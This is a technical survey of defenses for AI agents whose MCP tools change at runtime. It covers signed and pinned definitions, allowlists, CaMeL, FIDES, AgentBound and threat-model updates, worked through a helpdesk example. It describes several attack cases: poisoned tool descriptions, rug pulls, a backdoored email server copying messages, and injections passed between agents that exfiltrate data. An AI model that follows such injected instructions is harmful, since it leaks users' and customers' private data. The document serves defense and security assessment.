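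ETDI can also detect some changes outside the tool's definition. The provider may include in the definition a hash of the tool's API contract, which formally describes the requests its program accepts and the answers it returns. If the contract changes, so does the definition, and the user has to approve it again. But a provider can change what the program does without changing its contract. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool whose operator alters the server code so that it searches the user's documents for financial information, while the tool is still labeled version 1.0. If the signed definition and the contract stay the same, the hash still matches. ETDI's rules require a new version whenever the functionality changes, but a dishonest operator can break that rule. The signature wouldn't stop the search, though a separate limit on the tool's permissions might.

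The proposal also needs wide adoption. Providers have to protect signing keys, applications have to verify signatures, and users have to understand repeated approval requests. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge all of these difficulties.

### Trust on first use

Trail of Bits built mcp-context-protector, a tool that passes messages between the server and the agent application without requiring changes to either. It uses trust on first use, meaning the user reviews a server once and the program then treats that version as the reference.

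The program initially blocks a new server completely and doesn't pass its tool descriptions to the model. The user reads the server's general instructions, tool descriptions and parameter descriptions on the command line. If the user accepts them, the program saves the configuration and opens the connection. If a tool later changes or a new one appears, the program blocks only that tool. If the server's general instructions change, the program blocks the whole server, because those instructions can affect how the model uses every tool.

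This wouldn't help a user who approved a malicious description at the start, because the program would then protect the malicious version against changes.

Frequent updates can also lead to too many approval requests. Trail of Bits warns that users who see too many may miss signs of an attack or stop using the controls. It recommends that organisations whose servers change often have security engineers review updates centrally. This spares ordinary users but moves the work to the engineers. If a company uses 30 servers and each changes every two weeks, the engineers have 15 updates a week to review.

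A slow queue can make the company less safe, because some updates fix security holes. The NSA describes a flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers, that let attackers run code on the tester's machine. Version 0.14.1 fixed it. A company pinned to an earlier version would have stayed vulnerable until its reviewers approved the update. Reviewers need a fast route for security fixes and a way to switch off a vulnerable tool while they check the new version.

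mbgsec's *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025), a practitioner's response to the Trail of Bits post of the same name, doubts that developers will use such a program at all. They would have to set up their servers through it and not through the applications they already use, and they may prefer a gateway that also offers things like monitoring and caching. The objection is weaker where an employer can enforce the controls inside the agent application itself.

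### What a hash covers

Pinning protects only what goes into the hash. A company that runs a server itself can hash its code as well as its tool definitions, but the two together still leave gaps:

| Event | Does a hash of the definition reveal it? | Does a hash of the code reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator rewrites a description | Yes | Only if the description is part of the code |
| A publisher changes the code of a server the company runs itself | No | Yes |
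| An operator changes the code on its own remote server | No | The client can't compute this hash |
| Approved code downloads a new component when it runs | No | Only if the hash covers that component |
| A tool returns text containing an injection | No | No |
| The tool was already harmful when somebody approved it | No | No |

An unofficial server for the email service Postmark shows why code matters. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* reports that in September 2025 somebody changed the server's `send_email` function so that it secretly copied every message to an attacker. Users who automatically ran the latest version began leaking their email. Pinning the earlier version would have kept the old code in place.

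Even pinned code can change if it downloads parts of itself. *MCP-38* describes a server that loads its main functions from an outside network after approval. An attacker who breaks into that network can replace those functions without changing the package that reviewers checked.

A company that controls the whole deployment can record much more. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) proposes a signed manifest that covers a tool's definition, program file, configuration and feature switches, along with the versions of other services it relies on. A change to any of these creates a new version of the tool. But the operator decides what goes into the manifest, so anything left out can still change unnoticed. The method also gives outsiders little protection against a dishonest operator, who could publish an accurate-looking manifest and run something else.

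A signature doesn't make a tool safe either. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a signed document-scanning tool that kept data from earlier calls and later added it to requests to a service it was allowed to contact. Checking the signature and the pinned publisher key didn't prevent the leak in any of their trials, because the publisher had signed the hidden code along with the rest of the tool.

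### What administrators can enforce

Several companies now build these restrictions into their products. Between July and November 2026, the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Docker (*MCP access policies*) and the coding agent Cline, along with GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026), described these controls:

| Product | What an administrator can do |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Supply a fixed set of servers, allow or block servers by address or launch command, or turn MCP off |
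| ChatGPT | Choose which actions an app may take, and whether actions added later start enabled |
| GitHub Copilot | Allow or block servers by address or launch command |
| Docker's MCP gateway | Approve servers, withdraw access, require approval for tool calls and restrict servers that run directly on a user's machine |
| Cline | Block local servers or allow only approved ones, and block users' personal remote servers |

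ChatGPT's controls deal most directly with tools that appear after an assessment. An administrator can enable all new actions, only those that read data, or none. Read actions can still bring in private data or a stranger's instructions, which are two of the three ingredients of data theft. OpenAI also says that some apps don't support control over individual actions, so administrators can only manage access to the whole app. If a company connects a server itself, OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* makes that company responsible for checking that the server is safe before an administrator or owner publishes it.

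The lists in Claude Code and GitHub Copilot identify servers, not the content of their tools. An approved web address still matches after its operator rewrites every tool behind it. An approved launch command can also stay the same when the publisher releases new code, if it names a package without a version number. Anthropic and GitHub also warn against relying on server names, which users can choose themselves, so any server could be called "github".

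In Claude Code, users can add to the company's allowlist unless the administrator locks it. Anthropic also changed which servers the allowlist checks, so a server that a company had supplied but used the list to block could start loading after a software update, without notice. An assessor who relies on such a list should record the version of the application that enforces it, and test the list again after an upgrade.

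Employees may still get around the restrictions by using another agent. GitHub enforces its lists in the Copilot app, the Copilot command-line program and the code editor VS Code, so the lists don't apply to other agents on the same laptop. Network scans can find some unauthorized servers, but probably not a personal agent on an employee's own phone. Employees also have more reason to evade a rule that nobody has explained. Anthropic says blocked servers can disappear from Claude Code with no sign that company policy is the cause, and it advises administrators to tell users before introducing a restriction.

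### No additions at runtime

For sensitive work, a company can go further and allow no new tools while the agent is in use. Developers build the necessary tools into the application, and adding another requires a new release and a new assessment. Nobody has to judge individual requests for new tools, and the approved list is the same for every user.

Claude Code has a setting close to this. An administrator can install a configuration file with an empty list of MCP servers, usually through a device management system such as Intune on Windows or Jamf on a Mac. Claude Code then stops loading servers that users have added. To turn MCP off completely, the administrator must also leave unset the options that supply or permit other servers. Connectors that the desktop app delivers to its own sessions need separate controls in the organisation's account settings.

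With MCP turned off, Claude Code can still run commands on the user's computer, and an agent with a command line and internet access may be able to download a new program. A company that wants a closed toolset has to restrict those abilities too.

Such a strict rule makes little sense for an agent that only looks up public weather data. The NSA suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, and controlling access to sensitive data, such as health or financial records, separately and explicitly. A company could ban additions for agents that use the sensitive tools and use an ordinary approval process for the rest, as long as it keeps the groups apart. An agent that could use tools from both groups would fall under the ban.

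### The helpdesk with a fixed toolset

Suppose the company in the helpdesk example has adopted a fixed list. The employee who wants to book callbacks can't connect the calendar and asks for a review. The reviewer can't approve the calendar as it is, because it would complete the lethal trifecta. But if the reviewer just refuses, the employee may copy customer details into a personal assistant instead.

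The reviewer therefore asks what the employee needs. Staff phone the customers, so the calendar event needs no outside guests. The company writes its own small server with one tool, `book_callback`, which takes a ticket number and a time and adds an event to the employee's internal calendar. The tool can't send invitations or read existing events. The four tools together still can't send data out, so the reviewer can extend the original conclusion to cover them.

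The company pins the tool's definition and the server's code. If a developer adds a field for guests so that customers get reminders, the input schema changes and the hash no longer matches. Until a reviewer has looked at the new version, the assistant can't use `book_callback` and staff book callbacks by hand.

The company could have avoided the programming by using an outside firm's hosted calendar with the same restricted definition. The pin would still detect a guest field if the firm added one. But if the firm changed only its code, so that the tool shared every event with an outside address, the definition and its hash would stay the same and the assistant would keep using the tool.

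## Second view: design limits that hold for any tool

A web browser runs code from sites that its makers have never examined. This is reasonably safe because the browser confines every page in the same way, whoever wrote it. Designers of an agent could similarly assume that any tool may be hostile or may return text from an attacker, and limit what the application can do so that the harm still can't happen. The assessor would examine these limits and not the individual tools. The assessment would remain valid when a tool is added, because it wouldn't depend on which tools the agent has.

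This approach can handle changes that a pinned definition misses, such as new code behind an outside firm's hosted calendar. If the helpdesk application never lets customer data reach an outside calendar, the new code can't expose that data. Engineers could also examine one mechanism, and look at it again only when the application changes, instead of reviewing 15 server updates a week. Employees could connect a new tool the same day.

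### Meta's Rule of Two

The simplest limit applies to a whole session. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent may have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and the agent can't start again with an empty context, it must not act on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or the developers need some other reliable check. For example, an email assistant could read everything in the inbox but send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after the user has checked the draft.

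An agent can also switch properties during a session. It might browse the web without access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate when it gains access to internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, because an injection from the web may still be in the context.

Property C is broader than its counterpart in the lethal trifecta because it includes any change of state. The rule therefore covers tools that delete records or issue refunds, which the flag test missed. It is also stricter, and the original helpdesk assistant breaks it because `write_note` changes a ticket. Read literally, the rule would require an employee to approve every note, even though the assessor had accepted the risk of a misleading one.

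Meta claims that following the rule reduces the severity of the risks "deterministically", meaning the reduction doesn't depend on how the model reacts to an injection. It gives no figures for how many attacks the rule blocks or how many tasks it prevents the agent from completing, and it warns that users may approve requests blindly. The rule also depends on the application knowing which properties a tool has.

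### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A session-wide limit is crude, since one stranger's email can cost the agent an ability for the rest of the session. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a more precise principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. They describe six ways to build this in:

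| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a predefined list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing by way of the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change the content of a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
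| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans and calls tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text | Corrupt the quarantined model's answer |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Change the content of a call |
| Context minimization | The application removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Affect the step taken before the removal, such as a database query |

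Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten applications, from a file assistant to a software engineering agent. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so each pattern deliberately rules out some tasks. The action selector works poorly when the toolset changes, because somebody has to add each new action to its list. The dual LLM pattern is a better fit because its privileged model never reads any tool's results.

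### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, turns the code-then-execute pattern into a working system. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the day's tickets by email:

1. A privileged model receives the request and the tool definitions. It writes a Python program that reads the tickets, has them summarized and sends the email.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores each tool result in a variable, and the privileged model never sees the contents.
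3. A quarantined model with no tools writes the summary.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments and their origins against a security policy. A policy might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't authorized to read it.

A ticket can influence which branch of the program runs and can corrupt the summary, but it can't add a call that the program doesn't contain. Only the policy check can stop private data from going into a call that the plan allows. This check is also more precise than a sandbox. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, a sandbox that permits email will also permit a plausible email containing stolen data, whereas CaMeL can allow or block each message based on where its contents came from.

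Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested the design on groups of agents in which one agent delegates work to the others. They ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on every agent. Most of the improvement came from two models. The success rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. The researchers caution that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the benchmark's particular attacks, and that other tests have found successful attacks against every frontier model.

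CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points on a separate set of 112 professional tasks. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the reduction was 13.4 points. Peters-Gill and colleagues set no security policies, so these figures measure only the effect of the fixed plan. Real policies would block more attacks and probably more legitimate work.

All the attacks that still succeeded passed from one agent to another. In a demonstration, the researchers hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. The first agent treated the database's contents as untrusted and passed them to the coordinating agent, which also treated them as untrusted but then included a summary of them in its request to a third agent. The third agent treated the request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. The researchers' remedy,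 multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels. It stopped every attack, but completion rates fell by a further 3.2 points.

A tool connected at runtime may itself be an agent that another company runs. Multi-CaMeL protects the whole chain of agents only if every one of them keeps instructions separate from data. The user's company can't verify this for an agent on a server it doesn't control.

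New tools also create extra work. The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the output format to every tool. They call this a modest, one-time task for a given toolset. If employees keep connecting new servers, someone has to write a description for each new tool that lacks one.

### Newer designs and stronger attacks

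Fixed attacks can make a defense look better than it is, so *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses with attacks that adapt after each failure. PIGuard, a filter meant to recognize injected text, stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced task completion more than any other.

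Three alternatives restrict the agent's calls in other ways:

- **Progent** derives a policy from the user's request, updates it as the task proceeds, and blocks any tool call outside it. Adaptive attacks succeeded in 7.7% of cases on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 52.4% without a defense. It cost up to 7 points of completed tasks.
- **DRIFT** restricts calls to a plan and has a model judge whether new instructions conflict with the user's task. The attack rate was 6.4%, but completed tasks fell by 18 points, and by 25 points on Claude Haiku 4.5.
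- **ROPE**, from 2026, accepts a sensitive argument, such as a payee, only if its value traces back to the user. It cost at most 7 points, and attacks succeeded in no more than 11% of cases in any group of tasks. Several of the *AutoDojo* researchers also developed ROPE.

Attacks worked best when the user let outside content determine the agent's actions, such as by asking it to do everything on a to-do list. With no defense, the fixed attack succeeded on GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of these cases, compared with 43.3% when the user had specified everything. For such requests, Progent and DRIFT often allow only tools that read data. "Go through the new tickets" is such a request, so the helpdesk assistant might be unable to book callbacks under either design.

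### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that labels data and tracks the labels as the agent works. One label marks whether the data is trusted, and another lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result. For example, if Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one document and Ben, Cleo and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of the two.

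FIDES applies two checks to a tool call. A consequential call may go ahead only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted. (A policy can relax this for some arguments, such as the body of a message.) A call that sends data may go ahead only if

R ⊆ S

where R is the set of people who will receive the data and S is the set of people allowed to read it.

Without further measures, one email from a stranger would make the whole conversation untrusted and block every later consequential call. FIDES therefore puts untrusted results in variables and shows the model only the variables' names. If the task depends on whether an email requests a meeting, a quarantined model can read the email and return yes or no. The policy may accept this answer because a single bit cannot carry an instruction, but an attacker can still cause a wrong answer.

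The guarantee covers direct flows of data. Someone who could watch the sequence of tool calls might still infer something from the agent's choices.

In tests with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent, 21 on FIDES without its policy checks and none on FIDES with them. The benchmark's automatic scoring recorded three successes against the full system, which the researchers rejected after reviewing them by hand. Averaged over the four test environments, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES with its checks completed 50%. A basic agent under the same checks completed 42%, and this is the comparison behind the paper's claim that FIDES completes 8% more tasks. OpenAI's o1 model did better than GPT-4o. Both models are now old, so the loss in completed tasks may be smaller today.

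The labels in this experiment were unusually good because Costa and colleagues knew in advance where the attacks would appear. They marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company that connects an unfamiliar server doesn't know which fields attacks will use.

### The tool definition as a way in

CaMeL and FIDES guard against what a tool returns, but both trust the tool's definition. Peters-Gill and colleagues include tool descriptions in the trusted information that may shape a plan, and Costa and colleagues state the same assumption in their threat model. A poisoned description therefore reaches the model that makes the decisions. The fact-of-the-day tool in the WhatsApp attack could get CaMeL's privileged model to write a program that sends messages to the attacker's number. Fixing the plan in advance would not help, because the attacker would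 already have shaped it. A policy on who may read the user's messages could still stop the theft.

FIDES could handle this with a small change. In its general algorithm, the model's output inherits the labels of both the messages and the tool definitions. Costa and colleagues label every definition as trusted, but an application could label a new server's definitions as untrusted. The model's decisions would then be untrusted while those definitions were in its context, and FIDES would block every consequential call, even to tools the company had used for years. Someone could avoid this by writing a replacement description for the new tool, but they would first have to find out what the tool does.

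### AgentBound

A server that runs on the user's computer can also do harm without the agent's help, for instance by reading password files. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, address this with a system modeled on Android's app permissions:

1. The server comes with a manifest, a list of the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or connecting to the network.
2. When the server starts, the user narrows these down to a particular folder or web address.
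3. The server runs in a container, an isolated environment that gives it access only to what the user granted.
4. If the agent asks for a permission that the manifest doesn't cover, the system stops the run.

As long as the container software has no exploitable flaw, the server can't reach anything else on the machine, however its code or descriptions change. This limit holds for any local tool, but the user can't confine a remote server, which runs on its operator's machines.

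In tests on malicious servers, AgentBound blocked all nine attacks that tried to exceed the granted permissions, but it couldn't stop attacks that stayed within them. In one of these, a server's description told the agent to use a different server's legitimate payment tool to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to another address. The helpdesk theft would also get through, since the calendar server contacts only the calendar service it needs for ordinary bookings.

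The container added at most about 0.4 seconds to a server's startup time and an average of less than a millisecond to each operation. Bühler and colleagues didn't measure whether agents completed fewer tasks. They note that a new feature may fail until somebody updates the policy.

### Who labels a tool that nobody has seen?

Apart from a container's limits, most of these protections require somebody to know something about the tool. The Rule of Two needs its properties, and FIDES needs to know who receives its data and who could have written its results. The obvious source is the server, which can attach MCP's four behavioural hints to each tool. As the Model Context Protocol project explained in its March post, a client should assume the worst about any hint that is missing:

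| Hint | Question it answers | Value if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Can its changes destroy something? | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside systems or people? | Yes |

Clients must also treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Hints are therefore least useful when a server is unfamiliar, which is when the client most needs the information. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this problem when the project first discussed hints. Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore hints from untrusted servers. Many servers provide no hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults.

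Even accurate hints can't supply the three flags that the data-theft test needs. In March 2026 the project listed five proposals that would add to the vocabulary. Two had draft status, one on trust and sensitivity and the other on governance. The other three, `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`, had proposal status. GitHub and OpenAI wrote the trust and sensitivity draft together after running into gaps when they used MCP in their own products. A working group is also considering whether to label tool results as well as definitions, which would help with a calendar that contains entries from both the user and strangers.

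A company that runs both the server and the client doesn't have to wait, because its developers can put their own labels in the `_meta` field of MCP tools. Other clients won't recognize these labels, so this doesn't help with tools from outside the company.

Designing for the worst case means assuming that an unlabeled tool returns private data and text from strangers, and can send data out. A single unlabeled tool then gives an agent all three properties in the Rule of Two.

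### The helpdesk with and without labels

Suppose the helpdesk application uses FIDES's two checks and treats a calendar booking as a consequential action. Staff may read all customer records, and customers may read their own. Notes are exempt from the checks because only staff see them and the assessor accepted that some might be misleading.

First, the employee connects the calendar with an accurate label. According to the label, only the employee and the invited guests can see an event, and the tool's replies contain no text from strangers. The attacker then files the same ticket. The request fails both checks because it came from an untrusted ticket and the attacker isn't allowed to read the record.

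Now suppose the same calendar has no label. The application assumes that outsiders may see anything it sends to the calendar and may have written anything it gets back. The theft fails again, but so does much of the employee's work:

| Request | Honest label | No label |
|---|---|---|
| A ticket asks for an invitation containing another customer's record | Blocked | Blocked |
| The employee asks for a callback in their own calendar, with the customer's phone number | Allowed | Blocked |
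| The employee asks to send a customer an invitation with that customer's own bill | Allowed | Blocked |
| The employee asks for a callback for every ticket that requests one | Blocked, unless the policy accepts yes/no answers from a quarantined model | Blocked, because the events need phone numbers |
| The employee dictates "Team lunch, Friday at noon" | Allowed | Allowed |
| The employee dictates another event in the same session | Allowed | Blocked if the model has read the calendar's first reply |

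The employee connected the calendar to book callbacks, but without a label the application can't use it to book any that include a phone number. With an accurate label, the application can do most of this work, but the assessment then depends on the label staying true. If the operator starts sharing every event with another company, the label becomes false and the application keeps sending phone numbers. The same change does no harm with the unlabeled calendar, which never receives customer data. The assessor would have to record "Only the employee and the guests can see an event" as a validity condition for the labeled calendar.

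### Safe defaults and useful tools

The main objection to the second view is that cautious defaults make a new tool nearly useless, while lenient ones bring the original problem back. If the application assumed that an unlabeled calendar was harmless, the attacker would still get the record. Supporters of the approach have three replies.

The application could ask for approval only when private data is about to leave. The employee could then use the unlabeled calendar and answer one question per callback. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired people approve unsafe actions, and in the WhatsApp attack the stolen text was beyond the visible edge of the confirmation box. An application that tracks data could tell the employee that the invitation contains a customer's record and that the guest's address came from a ticket, which is much easier to judge than a long block of event text.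 According to the Model Context Protocol project, no MCP client in March showed even the existing hints in its approval requests.

The company could also limit what the new tool can do. The application could reject any calendar event with a guest outside the company, or follow ROPE's principle and accept a guest's address only if the employee typed it. Both rules stop the theft because the attacker's address is outside the company and comes from a ticket. The first rule also blocks invitations to customers, which the second allows if the employee types the address. Neither rule relies on the server, but somebody has to know which field contains the guests, and a different calendar might send invitations to any address in the description. These rules also don't stop the calendar's operator from reading the events.

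Finally, the company that runs the agent could label the tools itself. That brings back some of the review work the second view was supposed to avoid, though answering a few questions about a tool takes less time than reading its code. Software can help when the code is available. Bühler and colleagues had language models write AgentBound manifests for popular servers from their source code and documentation. For the 48 servers they checked against handwritten manifests, the two versions agreed on 96.5% of the entries. Most of the errors were missing permissions, which would make a server fail rather than expose anything. When they asked developers to check manifests for 96 servers, only 21 gave a clear verdict, and 17 of those approved. A manifest records what a server may reach but not who will read a calendar invitation, so a person would still have to supply that part of the label.

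The application can set some labels from facts it knows without asking anyone. For example, any data sent to a server outside the company's network leaves the company. The application can label the server accordingly as soon as an employee connects it, and the label stays correct even if the operator later rewrites every tool.

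## Third view: reassess at every change

A company can also allow changes to its agent and update the threat model with each one. The threat model then becomes a record the company keeps up to date, like a set of accounts. GitLab's *Threat Modeling HowTo*, the software company's guide for its own staff, takes this approach and describes a threat model as "never really done".

Companies that fix the toolset or build general limits still have to reassess. The helpdesk reviewer made a small reassessment when approving `book_callback`, by considering it together with the three existing tools. A labeled calendar under FIDES needs reassessment whenever its operator changes who can see events. Proponents of this view argue that since companies can't avoid the work, they should organize it well and do it at every change.

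An update also takes less work than a new assessment, because the assessor already has a list of the system's parts, likely attackers and assumptions, and only has to work out what the new tool changes. The assessor can also consider any kind of harm, not only data theft.

A threat model can become outdated even if the system doesn't change. GitLab has its teams revisit their threat model when people start using an unchanged feature in a new environment. Researchers also discover new attacks, so a toolset that looked safe in January may be vulnerable to a technique published in March, even though every pinned definition still matches. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that today's threat models might become obsolete as AI systems advance.

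### Continuous TRAIL

Trail of Bits' *Continuous TRAIL* explains how a client can maintain a threat model after the company's consultants have finished it. TRAIL (Threat and Risk Analysis Informed Lifecycle) groups a system's components into trust zones. A new component belongs in an existing zone if an attacker who gained access to something in that zone would automatically gain access to the new component.

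While a system is under development, Trail of Bits recommends keeping at least four things up to date:

- the trust zones
- the threat actors, who include ordinary users as well as outsiders
- the connections between trust zones
- the assumptions that matter for security, which include the validity conditions

The team doesn't have to track connections between individual components, so the record stays short enough to maintain. Once the system is stable, the team should also update the list of components, the paths each actor could take to reach them, the sensitive data and the security controls. An agent whose users keep connecting tools may never become stable, so its team should probably list the components from the start. For each risk, the team should also record how it fixed the risk or why it accepted it.

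Four questions determine whether a change requires an update. Does it add a component, a trust zone, a threat actor, or a connection between zones? A new tool is a new component, so the answer to the first question is always yes. The method then becomes the following procedure:

1. Add the tool and its server to the list of components, and place them in an existing trust zone or a new one.
2. List every new flow of data to or from the tool. If a flow crosses between zones, note how the system encrypts it and who has to log in.
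3. Add any new threat actor, such as the server's operator, and list what that actor can reach.
4. Write down every path by which each actor could reach the tool.
5. Examine each new connection. Does it violate an assumption or cross a trust boundary? What controls protect it? Can it give anyone access, data or outside connections they didn't have before?
6. If this reveals a risk without a control, change the design. If that is impossible, record the reason and prepare a response.
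7. Check that the running system actually enforces the controls.

The four questions can miss changes to an agent's existing tools. A rug pull on an approved tool adds no component, zone, actor or connection, so the reviewer would answer no to all four and leave the threat model unchanged. A team using this method for an agent should also ask whether the definition, code or access of an existing tool has changed.

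### The helpdesk reassessed

Before the employee connects the calendar, the helpdesk's threat model has three trust zones: the customers, the helpdesk application with its tickets and notes, and the customer records. Its threat actors are customers and staff. It assumes that the assistant has three tools and no others, that only staff can see notes, and that notes and answers appear as plain text. For the calendar, the procedure gives these results:

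| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Is there a new component? | Yes, the calendar server with its `create_event` tool |
| Is there a new trust zone? | Yes, the provider's machines, which an intruder in the helpdesk application wouldn't automatically control |
| Is there a new threat actor? | Yes, the provider, which can read every event |
| Which connections cross between zones? | One from the helpdesk to the provider, and one from the provider to the guests' mailboxes |
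| Do they violate an assumption? | Yes, the assistant now has a fourth tool |
| What controls protect them? | The employee may have to confirm a booking, but may not read the whole description |
| What can an existing actor newly do? | A customer can have somebody else's record sent to an outside address |

The last row describes the theft. The team could respond by replacing the calendar with `book_callback`, and would then test whether the new server rejects requests to invite guests.

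If the employee had connected the chat inbox instead, the procedure would also have found a new component and a new connection. But the inbox creates no route for theft, so the original conclusion would still hold, and the threat model would cover the larger toolset.

### Using the OWASP list

The procedure asks what an existing actor could newly do, and a reviewer who is thinking only about data theft may overlook other answers. OWASP (2025), an open-source security community, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. The list names ten types of risk, and a reviewer can turn each into a question about the new tool. Five of them are particularly useful for the calendar:

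| Type of risk | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Can an outsider's text redirect the agent? | Yes, through tickets, as the assessor already assumed |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | What harm can the tool do when it works as designed? | It can leak records, and it can send customers fake appointments from the company's own account |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Whose login does the server use? | The employee's, which may also give access to colleagues' calendars |
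| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Who can change the tool later? | The provider, at any time |
| Cascading failures | How far can one mistake spread? | The assistant could send hundreds of wrong invitations before anyone notices |

The fake appointments are a new finding. They require no private data beyond an email address, so a rule that protects customer records might not stop them. Auth0, which sells login software, summarizes tool misuse as the unsafe or unintended use of a legitimate tool, which fits this case well. The supply chain category covers runtime changes most directly. The security company Palo Alto Networks summarizes it as including connections to MCP servers that spread malicious logic while the agent is running.

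The list helps a reviewer think of threats, but it can't show whether a particular toolset has them. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) notes that security frameworks can include threats that nobody has systematically tested on working agents. The reviewer should therefore test important findings, for example by filing a ticket that asks for a fake appointment.

### Scanning code for new threats

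Working through these questions by hand takes skill and time. In November 2025, *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* listed automated threat modeling as future work. Several projects have since attempted it.

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, introduced MAESTRO, which divides a system of agents into seven layers and lists threats for each. The layers are foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents. Tools chosen at runtime raise many of the threats in the ecosystem layer, such as tampered registries and misleading descriptions of what an agent can do.

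*Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes a program called TITO that applies the MAESTRO framework to source code. It looks for calls to language models, lists tools and memory systems, traces how data moves between them, and reports possible threats. A team can run it on every pull request, where it compares the threats in the proposed code with those in the existing code and posts only the new ones as a comment. The team can also set it to block a change that introduces a serious threat.

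Leath and Huang ran TITO on an agent that could run commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. TITO found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats in about three seconds. One threat was that a user's text could influence the model, whose output went to the tools without any permission check.

Leath and Huang don't report how many threats TITO missed or how many false warnings it gave. Leath created TITO and Huang created MAESTRO, so an independent test would be valuable. They also say every agent with tools has critical findings. If so, a full scan would probably rate the helpdesk as critical with either the calendar or the chat inbox, and only the comparison with the earlier version could help a reviewer tell the two cases apart.

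TITO covers only the first three layers, so it doesn't cover the registry and marketplace threats in the seventh. Leath and Huang plan to add alerts for changes in an agent's registered tools. *Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) applied MAESTRO to a prototype network-monitoring agent, but one prototype isn't enough to measure how often the framework misses threats.

*ASTRIDE* (2025) uses diagrams instead of code. Image-reading models examine a diagram of the system's data flows, and a language model turns their predictions into a list of threats. The paper claims accurate results, but the program can't find the theft if nobody has added the employee's calendar to the diagram.

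### Toxic flow analysis

Invariant Labs (2025), by then part of the security company Snyk, proposed a method that works on an agent's live toolset. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* defines a toxic flow as a path from an attacker's instructions to sensitive data and then to a place where the data can leave.

The analysis takes in the tools from all connected servers and works like this:

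1. It builds a graph of the sequences in which the agent could use the tools.
2. It labels the tools with properties such as how trustworthy their data is, how sensitive it is, and whether the tool can send data out.
3. It searches the graph for dangerous sequences and scores them.
4. It warns the user about what it finds.

For the helpdesk with the calendar, the method should report `read_tickets`, `search_customers` and `create_event`, in that order. These labels correspond to the three flags of the lethal trifecta, so the method is close to an automated version of the flag test. The reviewer can also see from the graph which route to block.

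*X-AgentRed* (2026) shows in more detail how software can build such a graph. A language model agent lists each tool's effects and the preconditions for using it, then judges which effects can satisfy which preconditions. If E(a) is the set of effects of tool a, P(b) the set of preconditions of tool b, and R the set of matching pairs, the graph has an arrow from a to b when

(e, p) ∈ R for some e in E(a) and p in P(b)

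`search_customers` produces text, and `create_event` needs text for its description, so an arrow runs from the first to the second. If the assistant already has three tools, adding the calendar requires only six new checks of whether one tool's output can be another's input, one in each direction for each existing tool. The program then joins the arrows into longer paths, so these checks can reveal the theft even though no two tools are enough to carry it out. An arrow doesn't guarantee that the attack will work, since other preconditions may not hold.

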